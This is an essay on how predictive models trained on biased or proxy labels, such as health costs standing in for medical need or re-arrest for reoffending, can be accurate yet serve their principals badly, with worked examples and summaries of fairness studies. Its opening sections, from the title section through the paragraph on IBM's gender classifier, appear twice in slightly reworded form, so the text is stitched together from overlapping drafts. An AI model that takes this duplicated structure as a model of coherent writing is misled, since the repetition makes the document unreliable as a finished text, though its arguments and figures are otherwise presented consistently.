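# When predicting the world accurately conflicts with what the designers want

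## Three ways an accurate model can be the wrong model

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will come back to court, or how much care a patient will need. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers fit these models to their past records and use the estimates to decide how to treat people. A model can be accurate, meaning that its estimates match what happens, and still produce results that the people who commissioned it reject. This happens when the records reflect the effects of an injustice, or when acting on an estimate helps cause the estimated event.

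Most work on such cases comes from research on fairness in machine learning, but the concern is older than that field. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that psychometricians have studied whether educational tests are fair predictors of later performance since the 1960s.

### What training rewards

Most of these models come from supervised learning. For each past case, the builder records some features (facts available at the time of prediction, such as job history) and an observed label, the recorded outcome the model should predict. A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average loss, a number that grows as predictions move further from the labels. For a label that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and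 the label, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose that an event has probability p among cases with certain features, and the model gives it probability q. The expected squared loss is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) part is the same for every q. The rest, a penalty for misstating the probability, is zero only when q equals p. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the same penalty and classes both squared loss and log loss as "proper" scores, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting anything but the true probability. So with enough data and a flexible enough family of rules, training ends close to the probability of the label given the features. The builder's purposes affect that end point only through the choice of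 label, features and loss.

A predictive model's principal is the person or body whose wishes it ought to serve, usually someone other than its builder. Economists and legal scholars use the term for a party on whose behalf another acts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their analysis to AI, where the gap lies between the reward that designers specify and what people value. The model's objective is the quantity that training optimises, usually average loss against the observed labels. A construct, a term that *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes from the social sciences, is a quantity such as teaching ability or risk of reoffending that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can count. Often the principal cares about the construct but has only the label.

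### One promotion record, three possible wishes

A hypothetical firm has two groups of employees, A and B, equal in size and skill. Its biased supervisors promote 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The firm fits a model to these records. To keep the arithmetic simple, group membership is the only feature. Group membership here is a protected attribute, a trait that should not affect how people are treated. United States law recognises several such attributes, including race, sex, religion and disability status.

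A model that predicts 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B has an expected squared loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in each group. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an expected squared loss of 0.25, which is higher by (0.1)². The first model also has the lower log loss, at about 0.673 against 0.693. Training therefore selects the model that scores the groups differently.

This model wins because it distinguishes A from B, not because it is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. The firm promotes half of its employees overall, so the model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is also calibrated across the firm, though not within each group. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on outscoring forecasters, sets out an old decomposition of squared loss into calibration error and "refinement", the average variance of outcomes among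 cases that share a forecast. Both models have zero calibration error across the firm, so the whole difference of 0.01 in their loss comes from refinement.

The 0.5 model does satisfy demographic parity, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the standard textbook on the subject, proves that a score cannot have both demographic parity and calibration within each group if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. They do differ here, so one property has to be given up, and training with squared loss favors keeping calibration.

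Whether the model made the right prediction depends on what the principal wanted. The firm might want a forecast of promotions. A personnel office planning for next year's vacancies needs the predictions of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. So does a lawyer trying to estimate how badly the supervisors are behaving, because a prediction of 0.5 for both groups would hide the bias. Or the firm might want a measure of skill to help a committee decide whom to promote, in which case the groups should score alike. Or it might want the promotion rate of a fair firm. This kind of target is called idealised, because it is the label each case would have under conditions the principal regards as just. That rate depends on whether the number of senior posts is fixed. If it is, a fair firm promotes 50% of each group. If the bias only held B back, and the firm would have found posts for everyone who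 deserved one, a fair firm promotes 60% of each.

The records don't show which of these the firm wants. They reduce to four proportions: 30% of employees are in A and were promoted, 20% are in A and were not, 20% are in B and were, and 30% are in B and were not. A second firm with impartial supervisors could produce the same four numbers if it had denied B the training that A received, so that B really was less skilled. The algorithm would get the same input from both firms and return the same model. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in an imaginary hiring model trained to predict job performance ratings, which are lower for one group. The managers may discriminate, the workplace may be unwelcoming, or the groups' schools may have differed, and "we can't tell from our data" how much each contributes. They conclude more generally that statistics computed from features, groups,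 scores and outcomes do not reveal the mechanism behind a disparity.

Real promotion records are messier, but they can show the same pattern. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track workers at a large North American retail chain, where supervisors rate each subordinate on past performance and future potential. Women were 13% less likely than men to be promoted, although they were 7.4% more likely to get the top performance rating. Women's lower potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap, and those ratings underestimated them, since they went on to outperform men with the same ratings. A model fitted to this chain's promotions would accurately predict fewer promotions for women, but it would be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

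The study also shows why a principal cannot simply discard the suspect judgments. The potential ratings were biased, but they still helped predict future performance. Benson and colleagues calculated that if the firm ignored both potential and gender, the promotion gap would nearly disappear, but the expected performance of the people promoted would fall.

### Where the conflict comes from

Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. A model built to find good employees needs a recorded stand-in for "good", and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers a company that chooses rarely being late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will score worse on this label even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Such substitutions are routine. *Against Predictive Optimization*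 (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists what eight consequential systems are meant to predict and the stand-ins they use. For example, re-arrest or a missed court date stands in for pretrial risk, placement in foster care or repeated referrals for child maltreatment, and health costs for medical need. The usual checks may not expose the problem, because they use the same labels. In an example from *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), engineers fit a hiring model to performance reviews and test its fairness on reviews they had held back. The model can pass because the held-back reviews contain the reviewers' bias too.

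In other cases the label is accurate but its causes are unjust. A court can record with perfect accuracy whether a defendant turned up for trial, as Barocas and colleagues note. Yet some defendants miss the date to avoid prosecution and others because an employer would not give them the time off, and a model that predicts absence correctly will rate both as risks. Mitchell and colleagues make the point with a thought experiment in which we can measure offending perfectly, with no distortion from policing. The data would then be free of what they call statistical bias, a gap between the data and the world as it is. But the data would still contain societal bias, a gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be, because crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions about what counts as a crime.

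The promotion example can fall under either type, depending on what the principal wants to know. If the principal wants to know about skill, the label measures the wrong thing. The label does correctly record real promotions, so if the principal wants the promotion rate of a fair firm, the problem is how this firm chose whom to promote. The records are the same in both cases, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the type of conflict.

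In the third case, the prediction changes the outcome. The usual mathematics of classification assumes that actions based on the features cannot affect the label, an assumption that Barocas and colleagues describe as often violated. A low published forecast for the price of a house may put buyers off and lower the price. Setting a high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can itself make reoffending more likely, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. In the promotion example, if the firm offers a leadership course only to employees who score above 0.5, group A takes it and group B does not, and next year's promotions seem to confirm the model's predictions. The literature on performative prediction studies settings like this one. Unlike in the previous two cases, there is no single outcome, fixed in advance, for the model to be accurate about. Several forecasts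 might each come true if the firm acted on them, and low loss does not show which of them the principal would welcome.

### Why more data and better learners do not help

Ordinary inaccuracy is a different problem and often has a straightforward fix. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) recounts how researchers found that IBM's system for classifying gender from photographs did badly on dark-skinned women. IBM trained a new system on more representative data and reportedly cut the error rate for that group almost tenfold. The original labels were adequate, but there were too few examples of some people. Ten million more rows from the biased firm would not bring a similar improvement, because they would only move the estimates closer to 0.6 and 0.4.

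Bakalar and colleagues treat the health-cost algorithm, like the IBM system, as a case where fairness required only better machine learning, but the two cases seem to me only partly alike.

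## Three ways an accurate model can be the wrong model

A predictive model is a rule that uses the known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will come back to court, or how much care a patient will need. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers fit such rules to their past records and use the estimates to decide how to treat people. A model whose estimates prove accurate can still produce results that the people who commissioned it reject. This happens when the records reflect the effects of an injustice, or when acting on an estimate helps cause the event it predicted.

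Most of the work on such cases is in research on fairness in machine learning, but the concern is older than that field. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that since the 1960s psychometricians have studied whether educational tests predict later performance fairly.

### What training rewards

Most of these models come from supervised learning. For each past case, the builder records some features (facts available at the time of prediction, such as job history) and an observed label, the recorded outcome the model must predict. A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average loss, which measures how far predictions are from labels. If the label is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, squared loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Log loss is minus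 the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose that an event has probability p among cases with certain features, and the model gives it probability q. The expected squared loss is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) part is the same for every q. The rest is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives this penalty too, and classes squared loss and log loss as "proper" scores, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting anything but the true probability. So with enough data and a flexible enough family of rules, training ends close to the probability of the label given the features. The builder's purposes affect that result only through the choice of label, features and loss.

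A model's builder usually acts on behalf of someone else, whom economists and legal scholars call the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their analysis to the gap between the reward that AI designers specify and what people value. The principal of a predictive model is the person or body whose wishes it ought to serve. The model's objective is the quantity that training optimises, usually average loss against the observed labels. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the term "construct" into this debate from the social sciences. A construct is a quantity, such as teaching ability or risk of reoffending, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can count. Often the principal cares about the construct but has only the labels.

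### One promotion record, three possible wishes

A hypothetical firm has two groups of employees, A and B, equal in size and skill. Its biased supervisors promote 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The firm fits a model to these records, using group membership as the only feature to keep the arithmetic simple. Group membership here is a protected attribute, a trait that should not affect how people are treated. United States law recognises race, sex, religion and disability status, among others.

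A model that predicts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B has an expected squared loss of 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4 in either group. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a loss of 0.25, which is higher by (0.1)². Log loss is also lower for the first model, at about 0.673 against 0.693. Training therefore selects the model that scores the groups differently.

This model and the one that predicts 0.5 for everyone are both calibrated across the whole firm, which means that among the cases given probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. The 0.5 model is calibrated because the firm promotes half of its employees overall, and it fails only inside each group. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on outscoring forecasters, sets out an old decomposition of squared loss into calibration error and "refinement", the average variance of outcomes among cases that share a forecast. Since both models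 have zero calibration error across the firm, the whole difference of 0.01 in their loss is refinement, which is lower for this model because it distinguishes A from B.

The 0.5 model does satisfy demographic parity, which means that its predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), proves that a score cannot have both demographic parity and calibration within each group if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. If the firm minimises squared loss, it gives up parity.

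Whether that is the right choice depends on what the principal wanted. The firm might want a forecast of promotions. A personnel office planning next year's vacancies needs predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, and so does a lawyer trying to estimate how badly the supervisors are behaving, because a prediction of 0.5 would hide the bias. Or the firm might want a measure of skill to help a committee decide whom to promote, in which case the groups should score alike. Or it might want the promotion rate of a fair firm. This is an idealised target, the label each case would have under conditions the principal regards as just, and it depends on how many posts a fair firm would have. If the number of senior posts is fixed, a fair firm promotes 50% of each group. If the bias only held B back, and the firm would have found posts for everyone who deserved one, a fair firm promotes 60% of each.

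The records don't show which of these the firm wants. They contain only four proportions: 30% of employees are in A and were promoted, 20% are in A and were not, 20% are in B and were promoted, and 30% are in B and were not. Another firm with impartial supervisors could produce the same four numbers if it had denied B the training that A received, so that B was in fact less skilled. The algorithm would get the same input from both firms and return the same model. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem with an imaginary hiring model trained to predict job performance ratings, which are lower for one group. The managers may discriminate, the workplace may be unwelcoming, or the groups' schooling may have differed, and "we can't tell from our data" how much each contributes.

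Real promotion records are messier, but they can show this pattern. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track workers at a large North American retail chain, where supervisors rate each subordinate on past performance and future potential. Women were 13% less likely than men to be promoted, although they were 7.4% more likely to get the top performance rating. Women's lower potential ratings accounted for up to half of the promotion gap, but these ratings underestimated women, who went on to outperform men with the same potential rating. A model fitted to promotions at this chain would correctly predict fewer promotions for women, but it would be a poor guide to who would do the job well.

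The study also shows why a principal cannot simply discard the suspect judgments. The potential ratings were biased, but they still helped predict future performance. Benson and colleagues calculated that if the firm ignored both potential and gender, the promotion gap would nearly disappear, but the average future performance of the people it promoted would fall.

### Where the conflict comes from

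Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. A hiring model built to find good employees needs some recorded stand-in for "good", and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) considers a company that chooses seldom being late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this label marks them down even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Such substitutions are routine. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists eight consequential systems, with what each is meant to predict and the stand-in it uses. The stand-ins include re-arrest or a missed court date for pretrial risk, placement in foster care or repeated referrals for child maltreatment, and health costs for medical need. The usual checks may not expose the problem, because they rely on the same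 labels. In an example from *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), engineers fit a hiring model to performance reviews and test its fairness on reviews they had held back. The model can pass because the held-back reviews contain the same reviewer bias.

In other cases the label is accurate but its causes are unjust. Barocas and colleagues note that a court can record with perfect accuracy whether a defendant appeared for trial. Yet one person misses the date to avoid prosecution and another because an employer would not allow the time off, and a model that predicts absence correctly will rate both as risks. Mitchell and colleagues use "statistical bias" for the gap between the data and the world as it is, and "societal bias" for the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. They imagine that someone could measure offending perfectly, with no distortion from policing. The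 data would then be free of statistical bias but not of societal bias, since crime rates also reflect social structures, including decisions about what counts as a crime.

The promotion example can be either kind of conflict, depending on what the principal wants to know. The label measures the wrong thing if the principal wants to know about skill. If the principal instead wants to know the promotion rate of a fair firm, the label records real promotions correctly, and the problem is how those promotions were decided. The dataset is the same in both cases, so nobody can diagnose the conflict from it alone.

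An accurate model can also be the wrong one when its predictions change the outcome. In the usual mathematics of classification, actions based on the features cannot affect the label, but Barocas and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails. A low published forecast for the price of a house may put buyers off and lower the price. A court may set high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, the bail itself can make reoffending more likely. In the promotion example, suppose the firm offers a leadership course only to employees who score above 0.5. Only group A takes the course, and next year's promotions seem to confirm the model's predictions. In settings like this one, which the literature on performative prediction studies, no single outcome is fixed in advance. Several forecasts might each come true if the firm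 acted on them, and a low loss does not show which of them the principal would want.

### Why more data and better learners do not help

Ordinary inaccuracy is a different problem and often has a straightforward fix. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) recounts that after researchers found IBM's system for classifying gender from photographs did badly on dark-skinned women, the company trained a new one on more representative data and reportedly cut the error rate for that group almost tenfold. Ten million more rows from the biased firm would only make the estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 more precise. The health-cost algorithm is only partly like the IBM system, though the paper classes both as cases where fairness required only better machine learning. More cost records would have improved the algorithm's estimates of cost, but the remedy was to choose another label.

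Wrong labels also seem to do more damage than missing records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) switched a growing share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and, in separate runs, removed some of that group's records. Switching labels reduced the fairness of the resulting models considerably more than removing records did.

Better learning algorithms make the conflict sharper. Compare three models of the biased firm, in order of how well they fit its records:

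| Prediction for A / B | Squared loss on promotions | Gap between groups | Squared distance from equal scores of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.2425 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |

Each row is better than the one above it by the stated objective but worse for a principal who wanted a measure of skill. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves a general result of this kind. Under reasonable conditions, as a learned score approaches the lowest achievable loss, the upper bound on its calibration error within groups falls and its violation of demographic parity grows.

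Withholding the group column from the model can work, but only when the remaining features predict the group poorly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations of lending in which the recorded label depended on the sensitive attribute but the true outcome did not. In those simulations, leaving the attribute out reduced the bias on every measure. However, Barocas and colleagues show that many features, each barely correlated with sex, can together identify it with high accuracy, and a browsing history may be enough. A strong learner will find the pattern that a weak one would miss, because finding it lowers the loss.

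Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have described a similar effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising a proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. It also summarises an earlier experiment that used a fixed scoring model in place of human judges. As training moved the system away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell. A promotion model with richer features might do the same, improving as it picks up signs of skill and getting worse as it picks up signs of group. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys one proposed response, which is to limit how hard the system optimises. For the firm, this could mean stopping at 0.55 and 0.45, which would neither forecast promotions well nor measure anything else fairly.

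The firm's difficulty is that its objective leaves out something the firm knows or cares about. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that no one can write a complete contract for a large language model, meaning one that would match the model's behaviour to the principal's aims in every possible state of the world. The gap in the promotion model is much smaller. The firm has to state whether it wants a forecast, a measure of skill or the rate at which a fair firm would promote people. For the last two, it also has to supply facts that its promotion records do not contain, such as how skilled the groups are or how many posts there would have been.

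## When the recorded label is not what the principal cares about

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so algorithms help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, which KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) attributes to the company Optum. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the racial bias to its source.

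### A cost forecast standing in for need

The health system was the principal here, and it cared about patients' need for care, but the algorithm's label was cost. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, past costs, age and sex but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year. The hospital in the study used this forecast as a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and primary care doctors got a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

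Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

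When the researchers repeated the comparison with cost in place of illness, the gap almost disappeared. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so the fault lay in choosing cost as the objective. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers point instead to barriers such as transport, competing demands from jobs and distrust of the health system, and to the way doctors perceive Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". This is an example of label bias, in which the gap between a label and what it is meant to measure differs systematically between groups.

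To see how much the bias affected who qualified, the team simulated the programme without it. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result measures the bias but doesn't forecast whom a better algorithm would select, because the swaps went in only one direction and relied on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

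Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three new models on the same features and in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

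| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked highest. The change also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but that matters only if the principal wants to find them.

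The manufacturer repeated the audit on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the features or the training procedure. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

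Keeping cost as part of the index was defensible, because these programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to evaluate ten widely used algorithms of this kind. But a health system that wants both to save money and to treat the sickest patients has to decide how much each goal matters relative to the other, and it records that decision in the weights of the index.

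In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) later reviewed seven disputed algorithms and agreed that cost is a poor stand-in for need. They also discuss a similar problem with the Framingham score, an early calculator of heart risk. It predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients but left out heart failure, which is more common among them. A doctor who read the score as a measure of overall heart risk could therefore underestimate theirs. The American Heart Association's newer equations include heart failure. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life screening would add, which raises the concern that Black Americans' lower average life expectancy will make screening them look less worthwhile.

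Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, predicts spending to decide how much to pay health plans. The principal does need a dollar figure here, but past spending may still be the wrong basis for it. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes an attempt to set fairer spending targets for the payment formula.

### Why a better forecast of cost can be a worse measure of need

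*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information, an obvious response when its score misses sick patients, can make the score worse if the label is biased.

Suppose each patient has need N and access to care A, and that cost is N + A. The model's input is a symptom score S = N + e, where e is noise. N, A and e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of cost from S alone is S/2, which explains 0.25 of the variance in cost and has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with need. S/2 is also the best estimate of need from S, so training on cost has done no harm yet, and differences in access have only made the label noisier.

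If the data also include a postcode that reveals A, the best forecast of cost becomes S/2 + A. This forecast explains 75% of the variance in cost, but its correlation with need falls to 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41. A fairly healthy patient with good access can now outrank a sick one who seldom sees a doctor. If the three quantities are normally distributed and the programme takes the top 3% of scores, the average need of its patients drops from about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to about 0.9.

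Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result. Let Y be the construct, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the features that the builder might add. Adding Z changes the expected squared error on the construct by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)],

where Ŷ is the fuller model's prediction. The difference between the two variances is the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The covariance measures whether the fuller model's predictions rise and fall with the construct among cases that share the same X. In the example, the improvement is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the covariance is zero. The squared error on need therefore rises by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5. Ignoring every feature and predicting average need for each patient would give an error of 1.

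A simpler rule applies to a single extra feature that enters the prediction linearly. The builder should leave it out if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the construct is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the label. This rule doesn't exclude every harmful feature. The formula implies that even a feature that rises with need will make the score worse unless twice the covariance exceeds the improvement on the label. If the label differs from the construct only by independent noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

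The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of the original records, which Obermeyer's team had released in that form to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. They counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have enrolled. The second model would have enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it would also have enrolled more Black patients. So a health system that has only cost labels can still select patients more closely according to need by choosing which predictors to use.

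Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, found the same reversal using a label whose bias they controlled. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then trained models on a biased copy of the scores, made by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting b from women's. Some of these models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the text of each file. The researchers left gender out of the features, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. With b at 2.5, the top 20% of applicants by predicted score included almost no women.

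The paper also derives how much of the bias a model inherits. When the label's error depends only on group, the added bias is the difference between the groups' average errors, multiplied by how strongly the features signal group membership. For the embeddings, this multiplier was 0.91 out of a possible 1, so the model inherited nearly all of the bias.

As an alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that ought to matter, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Adding the embeddings to these features improved a model's predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the true scores. The test probably makes the list look better than it is, because the officers who gave the true scores use much the same criteria. Such a list also helps little when the bias favours something on it. In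 another run, the researchers biased the label towards applicants with economics, business or engineering degrees, and the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew.

### Re-arrest and reoffending

A judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the records show only whether the police made an arrest. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that arrests can stand in for crimes: many crimes are never detected, enforcement varies from place to place, and some groups face a higher chance of arrest for the same conduct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

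Suppose the police re-arrest half of the people who reoffend in a heavily policed district and a quarter of those who reoffend in a lightly policed one. Two defendants, one from each district, both have a 30% chance of reoffending. A perfect model of re-arrest gives them scores of 15% and 7.5%, and a court that detains everyone above 10% will detain only the first. Equal scores can also mislead, since a score of 15% means a 30% chance of reoffending in the heavily policed district and a 60% chance in the other. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites work by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell which found that even a small bias in the recorded labels can mean that a model that looks fair on re-arrest is unfair on reoffending.

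A model trained on re-arrest will adjust for policing in the wrong direction if it is given each person's district. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. If past offending predicts future offending and the district itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely to reoffend. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so the model raises their score.

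Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The re-arrest data were real, but there were no data on actual offending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions about how it relates to neighbourhood. If people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than others of the same age and arrest record, the model without location is better at identifying future offenders. If they offend sufficiently more, the model with location is better. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption is true. Arrest records can also influence where the police patrol next, which makes the gap between arrests and offending harder to measure.

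### How much biased labels change a model

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the 2025 study that switched positive labels to negative in a disadvantaged group, also measured the damage, mainly as the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model correctly identifies. The researchers biased only the training and validation data and measured the gap on unaltered test data. The last column of the table shows how well the remaining features identify a person's group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

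| Prediction task and groups | Gap with no labels switched | Gap with 20% switched | Gap with all switched | How well features identify the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No reoffending, White and Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment, White and other adults | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

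In the income data, switching one in five of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap to 0.21, as much as removing every woman from the training set did. The switched labels had the most effect where other features revealed a person's group, because the model could then learn to lower its predictions for that group. When *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* removed the most revealing features one at a time, the switched labels had less and less effect on the gap.

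The changes in the bottom two rows are small partly because the model got worse for both groups. It could not easily tell the groups apart in these datasets, so it also missed more of the real positives in the advantaged group. The small changes therefore do not mean that the bad labels were harmless. The reoffending figures have a further weakness because the study treats the original labels as correct, although they come from arrest records.

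Label bias can also mislead people who collect data to make a model fairer. Li and colleagues tested methods that choose which cases to label next, including some that try to close the gap between groups. In one experiment, they paired income records with a simulated construct, such as the income people deserve for their skills, on which women did as well as men. As the methods gathered more labels, the accuracy gap shrank when the researchers measured it against recorded income but grew when they measured it against the construct. Judged by the recorded labels, men even appeared to be the group that needed help. The same thing happened with tweets labelled for offensive language when the researchers deliberately used the annotators most biased against African American English.

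### Checking a label against the construct

Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the label matches the construct. They note that data alone cannot reveal it, as the promotion example showed. Their definition misses some cases. If the label is wrong for 10% of each group, but always too high in one and too low in the other, it favours one group even though the match rates are equal. A check must therefore consider the direction of the errors as well as their number.

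It is best to have a separate record of the construct, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. They could compare people with equal scores on a measure that the label had not shaped. Such a comparison can also show that a suspect label is sound. Critics objected that older equations for estimating kidney function rated Black patients as healthier than other patients with the same test results. Coots and colleagues report that these estimates were largely accurate for both groups, so the difference between the groups' estimates did not show that anything was wrong with the label. They also report that hospitals which dropped the race adjustment made Black patients look sicker than they probably were.

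The separate record can be limited to a small subset of people, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest for cases where measuring the construct for everyone would cost too much. The subset may be too small to train on, but it can show which features help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes Obermeyer's team compared.

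How people enter the subset matters. For a diabetes model, Coots and colleagues used a national health survey that asked participants whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them and also gave them a blood test. A label based on diagnosis alone would have missed people who rarely see a doctor. Blood tests taken from clinic records would have much the same flaw, since people have to visit a clinic to be tested.

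If nobody has measured the construct, researchers can still look for signs that a model has learned something else. Coston's test compares how well a score predicts acceptable stand-ins for the construct with how well it predicts something it should not measure, such as race. It first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison. Coston applied it to a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would get above-median grades in their first year. For 91% of the students in the test data, race was easier to predict from the model's output than first-year grades, final grades or passing the bar exam. A version trained to hide race from its predictions did not pass Coston's test either.

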